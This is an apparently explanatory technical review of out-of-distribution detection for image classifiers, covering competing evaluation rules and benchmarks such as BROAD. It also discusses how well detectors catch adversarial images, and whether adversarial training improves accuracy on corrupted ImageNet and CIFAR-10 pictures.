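Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose that a detector should accept every picture of a known class, however much its look has changed, and flag only new classes. They argue that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data, so a change of lighting or viewpoint is no reason to reject a picture. One of their benchmarks uses a network that identifies COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single source. The detector should accept chest X-rays from other hospitals and flag CT scans and X-rays of bones. Zhang and colleagues follow the same rule in the full-spectrum version of OpenOOD, where a blurry picture of a dog still belongs to the dog class.

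In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) want a detector to flag any unusual input, including corrupted, attacked and computer-generated images. They point out that flagging an input may be easier than classifying it correctly. A user may also want to know that an image is synthetic, or that someone attempted an attack, even if the label is correct. Mondal and colleagues consider it important to detect changes in appearance as well as new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of a system deployed at night, when the objects may be familiar but accuracy is likely to drop.

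A third rule is that the detector should flag whatever the classifier in use gets wrong and accept whatever it gets right. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, call this human-centric evaluation. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, take the same approach and call it model-specific.

| Picture and label | Full-spectrum rule | Any-shift rule | Error rule |
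|---|---|---|---|
| Clear horse, labelled "horse" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Clear horse, labelled "deer" | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Foggy horse, labelled "horse" | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Foggy horse, labelled "deer" | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Camel, any label | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The error rule is closest to what most users need, since a wrong label does the same harm whether fog or an object from a new class caused it. But the correct decisions under this rule depend on the classifier, so two detectors tested on different classifiers have different tasks. The detector is also supposed to accept a badly damaged image if the classifier happens to guess its label. The full-spectrum rule doesn't depend on the classifier, and is better for studying new classes alone.

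Users also can't tell from a flag alone what to do next. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues for identifying the kind of shift, because the risks and remedies differ. Removing noise may help a classifier recognize a horse in a grainy picture, but it won't help with a picture of a camel if camel isn't one of the classifier's classes.

### One set of scores, three winners

Here are nine invented pictures and the familiarity scores that three detectors give them. Each detector accepts a picture if its score is at least 0.5.

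| Picture | Classifier's label | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear horse | Right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Clear truck | Right | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Clear deer | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Foggy horse | Right | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Foggy dog | Right | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Noisy deer | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Blurred truck | Wrong | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
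| Camel | No right label | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Bicycle | No right label | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The number of mistakes depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Any-shift | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Error | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Detector A scores best under the full-spectrum rule because its only mistake is accepting the camel. But the classifier mislabels four of the eight pictures that A accepts, and only one of the five that detector C accepts, the blurred truck. C is therefore the better choice for someone who acts on the labels without checking them.

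Zhu and colleagues found this reversal in practice with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared the confidence baseline with GradNorm, a detector that uses the network's gradients, on four sets of unknown classes. The baseline's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's when every ImageNet validation picture counted as familiar, but 16.6 points better when only the pictures the network classified correctly did. Confidence tends to be low on pictures that a network misclassifies, and the usual test counts rejecting them as an error.

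For their own test, they set the threshold to accept 95% or 99% of the training pictures that the classifier labels correctly, then measured

detection error rate = (correctly labelled pictures flagged + all other pictures accepted) / all pictures

Zhu and colleagues applied this to nine detectors and 45 classifiers, using four sets of new classes and four sets of known ones, including ImageNet-C. No detector consistently beat plain confidence by a large margin. With the 99% threshold and a VGG-19 network, confidence had an average error 36.5 points lower than that of ViM, a newer detector that combines logits with hidden activations. With Swin-B, a more modern network, ViM's average error was 0.14 points lower. They conclude that progress in OOD detection may have been overestimated. That seems fair for users who want to catch errors of every kind, but the result doesn't rule out that newer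 detectors are better at finding new classes.

### How detectors for new classes handle other changes

Guille-Escuret and colleagues built BROAD to test detectors under the any-shift rule. ImageNet supplies the familiar pictures, and twelve datasets supply five kinds of unusual ones:

| Kind | Datasets |
|---|---|
| New classes | iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O |
| Attacks | PGD and AutoAttack |
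| Synthetic pictures | ImageNet classes drawn by two image generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion |
| Corruptions | Defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness, all at the highest severity |
| Several labels | 2,000 photographs that each show at least two ImageNet classes |

A photograph of a dog beside a cat has no single correct label, although both classes are known. A system that looks for dangerous objects might label a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat" and treat it as harmless. As a control, Guille-Escuret and colleagues used photographs from the same collection that showed only one of the selected classes. Detectors did little better than chance on these, so in the main set they mostly detect the presence of several objects.

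The table gives AUROC, in per cent, for a vision transformer:

| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| Maximum logit | 95.3 | 59.7 | 66.1 | 83.6 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 | 73.8 |
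| Combination of eight scores | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

Detectors that easily find new classes can be close to chance at detecting adversarial attacks. Averaging Mahalanobis distances over all layers detects attacks and corruptions best, probably because it includes the early layers, which are sensitive to texture. But this detector usually scores a picture of two known objects as more familiar than an ordinary ImageNet picture.

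The combined detector learns which combinations of scores are normal for clean, correctly labelled pictures, so it can flag a picture with an odd combination even if each score is ordinary on its own. On some networks it takes up to 14 times as long as classifying the picture. A faster version with five scores adds at most 25% to classification time and still averages 82.7% on the transformer. In 2026, Mondal and colleagues tested 21 detectors on both OpenOOD and BROAD. Only their own method, PLF, was among the top three for every dataset and network.

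Flagging a corrupted picture is correct under the any-shift rule but a mistake under the full-spectrum rule. The choice of rule matters because detectors have picked up corruptions more easily than new classes. With a ResNet-50, all 17 existing detectors separated corrupted pictures from clean ones better than they separated new classes. The energy score had an AUROC of 91.1% for corruptions and 73.8% for new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports the same pattern, with detectors giving ImageNet-C pictures lower familiarity scores than pictures of new classes.

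BROAD includes only the most severe corruptions, and even some of those can be hard to detect. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) tests a detector designed for changes in appearance. In one set of results, its AUROC at the highest severity was 88% for changed contrast but 54% for changed brightness. Brightness is one of the corruptions that classifiers handle best, so missing it would matter little under the error rule.

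The results for attacks need more caution because the attacks were unusually weak. Undefended networks normally fall to almost zero accuracy under attack, but BROAD's ResNet-50, which had no special defence, kept 39.3% under PGD and 28.2% under AutoAttack, and the transformer kept 50.8% under AutoAttack. Many of the attacked images were therefore still classified correctly. The attacks also targeted only the classifier, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues acknowledge that attacks aimed at the detector usually go undetected.

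Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested whether detectors could find errors, and the ranking of methods barely changed. They suggest that a developer may not have to choose between detecting shifts and detecting errors. However, this test compared altered pictures that the network mislabelled with clean pictures that it labelled correctly. It left out altered pictures that the network labelled correctly, which the any-shift rule and the error rule treat differently.

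### The cost of accepting altered pictures

Dai and colleagues, who developed the OCO detector, tested ten detectors in 2026 with and without altered pictures among those to accept. Both tests used the same five sets of unknown classes. For the full-spectrum test, they added three altered versions of ImageNet to the familiar pictures: ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs), 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions). The table gives averages over the five sets, in per cent:

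| Network and detector | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, full-spectrum | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, energy | 82.0 | 67.5 | 57.5 | 71.4 |
| Vision transformer, OCO | 86.0 | 73.2 | 47.3 | 63.2 |
| DINOv2, energy | 80.6 | 66.5 | 54.7 | 68.1 |
| DINOv2, SHE | 81.1 | 54.4 | 59.4 | 87.3 |
| DINOv2, OCO | 87.8 | 77.4 | 38.7 | 55.7 |

Average AUROC fell by 10 to 15 points for every detector on both networks, except SHE on DINOv2, where it fell by 27. SHE compares an image's activations with stored patterns for the known classes. On SSB-hard, the hardest set, the energy score's AUROC on DINOv2 fell from 63.6% to 48.0%, slightly worse than guessing.

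The averages understate the problem because the familiar pictures still include all the clean ones. If half the familiar pictures were altered, the drop in the transformer's energy-score AUROC from 82.0% to 67.5% would imply an AUROC of about 53% on the altered ones alone. That is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the score would barely distinguish an altered picture of a known class from a picture of an unknown one.

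Corruption accounts for only part of the drop, and rejecting altered pictures isn't always harmful. In a 200-class experiment, Dai and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 94.0% of clean pictures, 76.2% of those from ImageNet-C and 44.8% of those from ImageNet-R. Under the full-spectrum rule, the detector should accept all the drawings and cartoons in ImageNet-R, although the classifier mislabels more than half of them. Under the error rule, the detector should flag the mislabelled ones.

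The problem also arises without artificial corruptions. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) counted ObjectNet pictures of known classes as familiar. These pictures show objects from unusual angles and against cluttered backgrounds, and most detectors did noticeably worse on them.

Yang, Zhou and Liu try to solve the problem by removing the effect of style from the familiarity score. Their method, SEM, assumes that a picture's features divide into a part that shows the class, x_s, and an independent part that shows the style, x_n. The probability of the whole is then the product of the two, so

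s(x) = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

SEM estimates p(x) from a late layer of the network, which reflects both class and style, and p(x_n) from the averages and spreads of signals in the first layer, which mostly reflect style. Here are some invented values:

| Picture | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | SEM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear horse | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Foggy horse | −6 | −5 | −1 |
| Clear camel | −7 | −1 | −6 |

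The foggy horse's log p(x) is almost as low as the camel's. Subtracting the style part gives the foggy horse the same score as the clear horse. Yang, Zhou and Liu report large improvements on their three benchmarks, but the independence assumption cannot hold exactly. Thick fog changes the style but also hides the horse's features, which lowers p(x_s) too.

### Can a detector catch attacked pictures?

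A developer who cannot make a classifier robust can try to have it detect attacks and refuse to answer. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, tried this with a network that redraws each image from its own description of the predicted class. If an attack makes the network classify a 4 as a 9, the redrawn 9 will not match the original image, and the detector flags it. They measured the undetected rate, which is the share of attacked images that fool the classifier and escape the detector.

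On handwritten digits, the detector's threshold was set to reject 5% of clean images. PGD attacks fooled the classifier 99% of the time, and the detector caught every case. Another attack, Carlini-Wagner, went undetected 19% of the time. The detector also worked on corruptions. The classifier mislabelled 83.7% of foggy digits, but the detector caught almost all of those errors.

An attacker who knows about the detector is a harder test. Qin and colleagues built an attack designed to produce both a wrong label and a good match with the redrawn picture. It produced undetected pictures but fooled the classifier less often. They also describe an earlier detector that caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 until a later attack reduced this to less than 2%.

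Testing a detector on unfamiliar attacks is useful, but easier than testing it against an attacker who tries to evade it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that combine vision and language. In one test, the developers choose the detector's features using one attack method and measure detection on another, with a threshold meant to flag 2% of clean pictures. A good result would show that the detector doesn't depend on traces specific to one attack method, but not that it can withstand deliberate evasion.

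### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting altered images is not an easy alternative to classifying them correctly. A detector is robust on an image if it accepts the clean version with the right label and, for every change of size up to ε, either flags the result or still gives the right label. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that labels every image and is robust to changes of size up to ε/2.

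Suppose an attacker has changed a picture of a horse by at most ε/2. The new classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on the attacked picture. If the detector accepts it, return the label.
2. If the detector flags it, search all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that picture's label.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the clean horse picture, which is within ε/2 of the attacked one. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean picture. Within that distance the detector accepts only pictures that it labels "horse", so that label is correct. The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

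The search would take far too long with a real network, so this method is not a practical way to build classifiers. It is mainly useful for checking published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, when the best known classifier had only 30%. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. Most of the detectors' developers had tested them only on fixed attacks.

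Better classifiers have appeared since then, but some of the claims remain implausible. The results reported for the Mahalanobis detector imply that a classifier exists with at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 10/255. Even at the smaller budget of 8/255, the top classifier on RobustBench reaches only 75.3%. This is a reason to doubt that the detector's good results on BROAD's attacks would hold against an attacker who targeted it.

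Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector works. One of the two detectors that passed was the one whose success rate fell from 99% to under 2%. Its results implied a robust accuracy of 66% at 4/255, well below the 79% that the best classifier already had.

The proof also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε, though the detector may flag more clean pictures. It flags any picture that is within ε/2 of another picture the classifier labels differently. Detection can therefore give the same robust accuracy at twice the perturbation size. Results for certified defences closely match this. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier has a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector that is fast enough to use has 37% at 8/255.

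A fast, robust detector may exist even if no equally fast, robust classifier does. Tramèr doubts that extra computation when the model is in use would help much, because a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. This argument comes from experience and is not part of the proof.

The proof also requires a measure of distance under which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The theorem therefore does not cover stickers and other patches, because two small patches in opposite corners do not combine into one small patch. Detecting patches may be easier. *SpaNN* (2025) reports higher detection rates and fewer false alarms than competing patch detectors in nearly all its tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

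A detector that a determined attacker can evade still has some value. Guille-Escuret and colleagues note that it can stop ready-made attacks developed against another network, which forces the attacker to design a new one.

### Combining everything in one score

Spratling (2023) argues in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* that testing on one type of picture is misleading. A classifier's results on ordinary test pictures don't show how it handles unknown classes, and testing it only on unknown classes leaves out whether it labels known ones correctly. Spratling therefore proposes a single score over known, corrupted, attacked and unknown pictures. A developer could no longer improve the result by making a system reject nearly everything, because rejecting pictures of known classes would lower the score.

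A single score can still hide a serious weakness. Suppose a tester uses equal numbers of four types of picture and counts a success whenever the system labels a known class correctly or rejects an unknown one. These two invented systems get the same score:

| System | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Unknown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 80% | 0% | 65% | 60% |
| Y | 75% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 60% |

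X would be right 80% of the time without attackers, and Y about 62%. If an attacker could alter every picture of a known class, X would label none of them correctly.

BROAD's averages have the same problem. On the transformer, the all-layer Mahalanobis detector has a slightly higher average AUROC than plain confidence (73.8% against 72.9%). Without attacks, which many systems will rarely face, confidence has the higher average (76.5% against 70.8%). The average weights the five kinds of picture equally, which will suit few real systems. Separate results for each kind would let developers choose weights that match the pictures they expect and the harm each error would do.

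## Checking whether adversarial training helps with corrupted images

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. Fog and blur change an image far more than the attacks used in training usually can, so the training is not guaranteed to help with them. In published tests, adversarial training has mostly raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and lowered it on corrupted ImageNet images. On both datasets, accuracy tends to drop most under fog and reduced contrast.

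### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after the most harmful change within the budget:

minimise over θ: average, over (x, y) from D, of [ maximum, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The maximum is the attacker's task and the minimum is the developer's. Developers approximate the maximum with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). Training repeats these steps:

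1. Take a small batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Attack each picture, using the network's current weights.
3. Calculate the loss on the attacked pictures, keeping the original labels. An attacked horse is still labelled "horse".
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then take the next batch.

The attack has to start again for every batch, because an image change that fooled the network before a weight update may not fool it afterwards. Each attack step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step attack makes training take roughly eleven times as much. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) mostly used one-step attacks, which only double the compute. One-step training works as well as training with several steps if the perturbation budget is small enough, but with a large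 budget it can produce a network that resists one-step attacks and is still vulnerable to PGD.

### The argument from Gaussian noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the main theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to help with corrupted images. It relates the error rate under random noise to the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

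Suppose that the boundary between "horse" and every other class is flat near a picture, and that it lies at a distance d. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The error rate under noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. Solving for d gives

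d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If these range from 0 to 1 and the noise has σ = 0.1, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. If the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, the nearest error is about −0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.01), or 0.23, away. That is about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. The gap doesn't require an unusual boundary, because random noise spreads its length over 150,528 directions, while an attacker can put the whole change into one.

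The same formula shows why training against tiny changes could help with much larger random ones. If training moves the boundary from a distance of 0.05 to 0.15, the error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 falls from 31% to 7%, because the boundary has moved by one standard deviation of the noise in the direction toward it.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially departed most from the formula, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted. It also tolerated more noise than an ordinary network, as it should if the argument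 is right.

Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a network mislabels a share μ of noisy copies, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A network can therefore be robust around noisy pictures only if it makes very few errors on them. But robust accuracy usually concerns changes to the clean picture, and the formula for distance from the clean picture still depends on the boundary being flat.

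That assumption can fail when a picture has more than one boundary nearby. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246 from the share of noisy copies labelled "miniature poodle", and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, found an error at 0.024 because the poodle boundary was not the closest.

The failure is more serious on MNIST's handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted small attacks but was less accurate than an ordinary network under noise. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When random pixels turned black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The network seems to have learned to turn each pixel black or white, which removes small changes without moving the decision boundary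 farther from the image in every direction.

Measuring accuracy on noisy images is a useful check on a new defence. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. These defences had relied on giving attackers misleading gradients, and a test with random noise doesn't use gradients.

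The argument covers only noise that changes each pixel independently. Fog lightens large areas together, so the formula doesn't predict how a network will respond to it.

### Gains on CIFAR-10

Ford and colleagues compared Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with a budget of 8/255, with an ordinary network on 15 corruptions (a slightly different list from the usual one). The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities:

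| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | +29.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | +23.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | +11.3 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | +8.2 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | −0.7 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | −6.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | −15.2 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | −17.7 |
| All 15 | 76.3 | 80.9 | +4.6 |

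Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about nine points, which is enough to explain the drop under changed brightness and the drop of about eight points under the mildest fog. It lowered accuracy much more under the most severe fog (from 76.6% to 44.2%) and the most severe loss of contrast (from 85.7% to 55.3%), and the drop in clean accuracy cannot explain those losses.

Croce and colleagues looked for the same effect in the RobustBench models, which then included 39 CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness and 17 trained for ℓ2 robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on CIFAR-10-C, and the improvement over ordinary training was clearest for the ℓ2 group. But the more robust networks often had higher clean accuracy too, and some had been trained on extra data, so the correlation does not prove that resistance to attacks caused the improvement.

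The advantage of ℓ2 training may come partly from its smaller budget. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 networks also lose less clean accuracy.

Kireev and colleagues tested the effect of the budget by training the same 18-layer network with different values of ε. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% after ordinary training, 82.7% with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. A larger budget reduces clean accuracy more, and beyond some point this loss outweighs the benefit on corrupted images. The result at 8/255 is worse than the one Ford and colleagues obtained, probably because the two groups used different networks and training settings.

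The best ℓ2 budget, 0.1, gave 83.4% accuracy on corrupted images and lowered accuracy on clean ones by only 1.5 points. The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C typically have an ℓ2 length at least ten times greater than that budget, so training against tiny changes helped with much larger ones, as the flat-boundary argument suggests it can. Kireev and colleagues chose their budgets using the test corruptions, which could have inflated the results. They report the same results when choosing budgets on the benchmark's separate tuning corruptions, although those closely resemble the test corruptions.

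Kireev and colleagues also asked why adversarial training did better than adding Gaussian noise to every training picture, which reached 80.5%. In a picture with thousands of pixel values, Gaussian noise of a given strength almost always has nearly the same length, so the network is trained only on pictures at about that distance from the originals. When they trained a network on noise with σ = 0.05, its loss was lowest at almost exactly that noise level and higher on cleaner pictures. Adversarial training avoids this weakness because it searches the whole region up to its perturbation budget. Noise training also avoids it if half of each batch is left clean, and that version reached 85.0%, more than adversarial training. However, its score benefits from the noise in the test set.

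### Losses on ImageNet

The gain nearly disappears on larger images. Kireev and colleagues also trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, again choosing the best budget for each method. Accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% after ordinary training, 47.7% after ℓ∞ adversarial training and 48.4% after ℓ2 adversarial training.

Larger budgets have done real harm. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PIXMIX*, compared three ways of training on all of ImageNet. Their ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, twice the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Lower is better in every column:

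| Training | Clean error | mCE on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Mean flip rate on ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 78.2% | 61.0% | 58.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 45.5% | 92.6% | 68.0% | 38.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 37.2% | 85.5% | 64.9% | 29.2% |

Error also rose on ImageNet-C-bar, so the harm extends beyond the 15 usual corruptions. Flip rates fell sharply, so the adversarially trained networks were more consistent, though more often wrong. The only exception was gradually changing brightness, where the flip rate rose from 62% to 80% with ℓ∞ training and to 64% with ℓ2.

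Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found a similar loss of accuracy in networks that other groups had trained. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a ResNet-152. The losses were especially large for the fog and contrast corruptions.

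Their figures also raise a problem for the argument from noise. They give each average with and without the three noise corruptions, so we can calculate the accuracy on noise alone. With adversarial training, it fell from about 27% to 17% for the ResNet-50 and from about 33% to 31% for the ResNet-152. Ford and colleagues could not check this case because no robust ImageNet network was publicly available when they wrote. The formula can still hold for each picture that a network labels correctly when clean. But the adversarially trained networks label far fewer clean pictures correctly, and on ImageNet that loss was larger than any gain under noise.

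An earlier result is also now much weaker evidence that adversarial robustness improves corruption robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, improved accuracy on corrupted versions of Tiny ImageNet. But Rusak and colleagues point out that later research found the method did not make networks more robust to attacks, so adversarial robustness probably did not cause the improvement.

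### Would relative mCE reverse the result?

The adversarially trained ImageNet networks have a much higher error on clean images, so they have less accuracy to lose. Relative mCE, which compares each network's rise in error with AlexNet's, could therefore favour them. A rough calculation is enough to check this.

AlexNet's average accuracy on ImageNet-C is 21.1%, so its average error is 78.9%. Multiplying that error by another network's mCE gives an estimate of that network's average error on corrupted images. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, ResNet-50's error rises by about 37 points and its relative mCE is 105%, so AlexNet's error must rise by about 35 points.

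| Training | Clean error | Estimated error on corrupted pictures | Rise | Estimated relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 62% | 38 points | 108% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 45.5% | 73% | 28 points | 79% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 37.2% | 67% | 30 points | 86% |

Relative mCE would reverse the ranking. The real values would differ somewhat from these estimates, because the score divides by AlexNet's rise separately for each corruption, but gaps of more than 20 points are unlikely to close. The 35-point figure does not affect the order of the estimates, since all three are divided by it.

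The adversarially trained networks still mislabel more corrupted pictures, but the reversal suggests that the training has some benefit that their lower accuracy on clean pictures hides. The ℓ∞ network does better under corruption than at least one ordinary network with similar clean accuracy. AlexNet's clean error is about 44%, close to the ℓ∞ network's 45.5%, but its error on corrupted pictures is about six points higher.

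*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* separates these two comparisons. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on altered pictures minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy. Relative robustness is its accuracy on altered pictures minus that of the same model without the special training. The researchers tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks on neighbouring video frames, counting each network's worst answer within a short stretch of video. On one of the two video sets, average effective robustness was +6.7 points, but average relative robustness for the ResNet-50 networks was −8.5 points. A developer choosing between training methods needs the relative figure, while the effective figure is more useful to a researcher who hopes to keep the benefit and avoid the loss of clean accuracy.

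Robust models have since recovered part of that lost accuracy. The leading robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison makes fewer errors on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50 in the *PIXMIX* experiment. The losses measured in 2020 and 2021 are therefore a poor guide to how today's best robust models handle corrupted images, although those models should be compared with ordinary models that have also improved.

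### Why noise and fog give opposite results

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the split between corruptions by frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves alternate every few pixels and carry fine detail. For a corruption c, the share of its effect at high frequencies is

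‖ H(c(x) − x) ‖² / ‖ c(x) − x ‖²

where H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. The share is large for noise, which spreads evenly over all frequencies, and for many kinds of blur, which remove fine detail. It is small for fog and contrast, which mainly alter broad areas.

Ordinary networks rely heavily on fine detail. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested an ImageNet network on pictures with only the high frequencies left, it still reached 50% accuracy, although a person could see almost nothing in them. Adversarial attacks can exploit this detail, so training on them teaches the network to ignore it and rely more on broad areas of the image. This helps when noise or blur spoils the detail but hurts when fog alters the broad areas.

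One experiment added a single wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the error for each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. A second experiment added strong noise limited to the lowest frequencies, and the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. A network trained on Gaussian noise behaved much like the adversarially trained one in both experiments.

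A further experiment forced a network to rely on low frequencies by blurring the fine detail out of its input images, without using any attacks or noise. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 74.5% under shot noise and fell from 90.0% to 81.9% under fog. This is good evidence that the preference for low frequencies causes at least some of the split, since nothing else about the training was meant to produce it.

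Because of these losses, whether adversarial training appears to help can depend on how the errors are averaged. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, it raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77.3% to 81.0%, but mCE worsened from 100% to 108%. They calculated mCE by dividing the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error on the same corruption, then averaging the results. The ordinary network rarely failed under fog or changed brightness, so the adversarially trained network's error was more than two and a half times as high on both. Without those two corruptions, its mCE would have been about 84%.

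Frequency does not explain everything, because training on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog made accuracy on foggy images worse. Yin and colleagues found that it fell from 96.1% to 90.9% under the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% under the most severe. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because natural images carry most of their content in the low frequencies.

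The evidence for the frequency account is also narrower on ImageNet, where the networks examined included some trained on Gaussian noise but none trained on attacks. Even the effect of noise training on accuracy under fog depends on the image files used. When Ford and colleagues generated the fog in memory, noise training lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6% at the highest severity. On the benchmark's saved JPEG files, it lowered accuracy only from 42.9% to 40.3%, and it raised accuracy slightly under mild fog. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. A pattern measured on one CIFAR-10 network may therefore not hold for a different architecture trained on larger images.

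### Adversarial training next to other methods

A developer who cares only about corruptions has better options than adversarial training alone. The table shows the percentage accuracies that Kireev and colleagues measured on corrupted images. RLAT is their variant of adversarial training, which applies small worst-case changes to the signals inside the network as well as to the image. The consistency loss penalises a network for giving different answers to altered copies of the same image.

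| Training | CIFAR-10-C | 100-class ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 83.4 | 48.4 |
| RLAT | 84.1 | 48.8 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 52.3 |
| AugMix and RLAT | 88.5 | 54.8 |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 88.6 | 59.3 |
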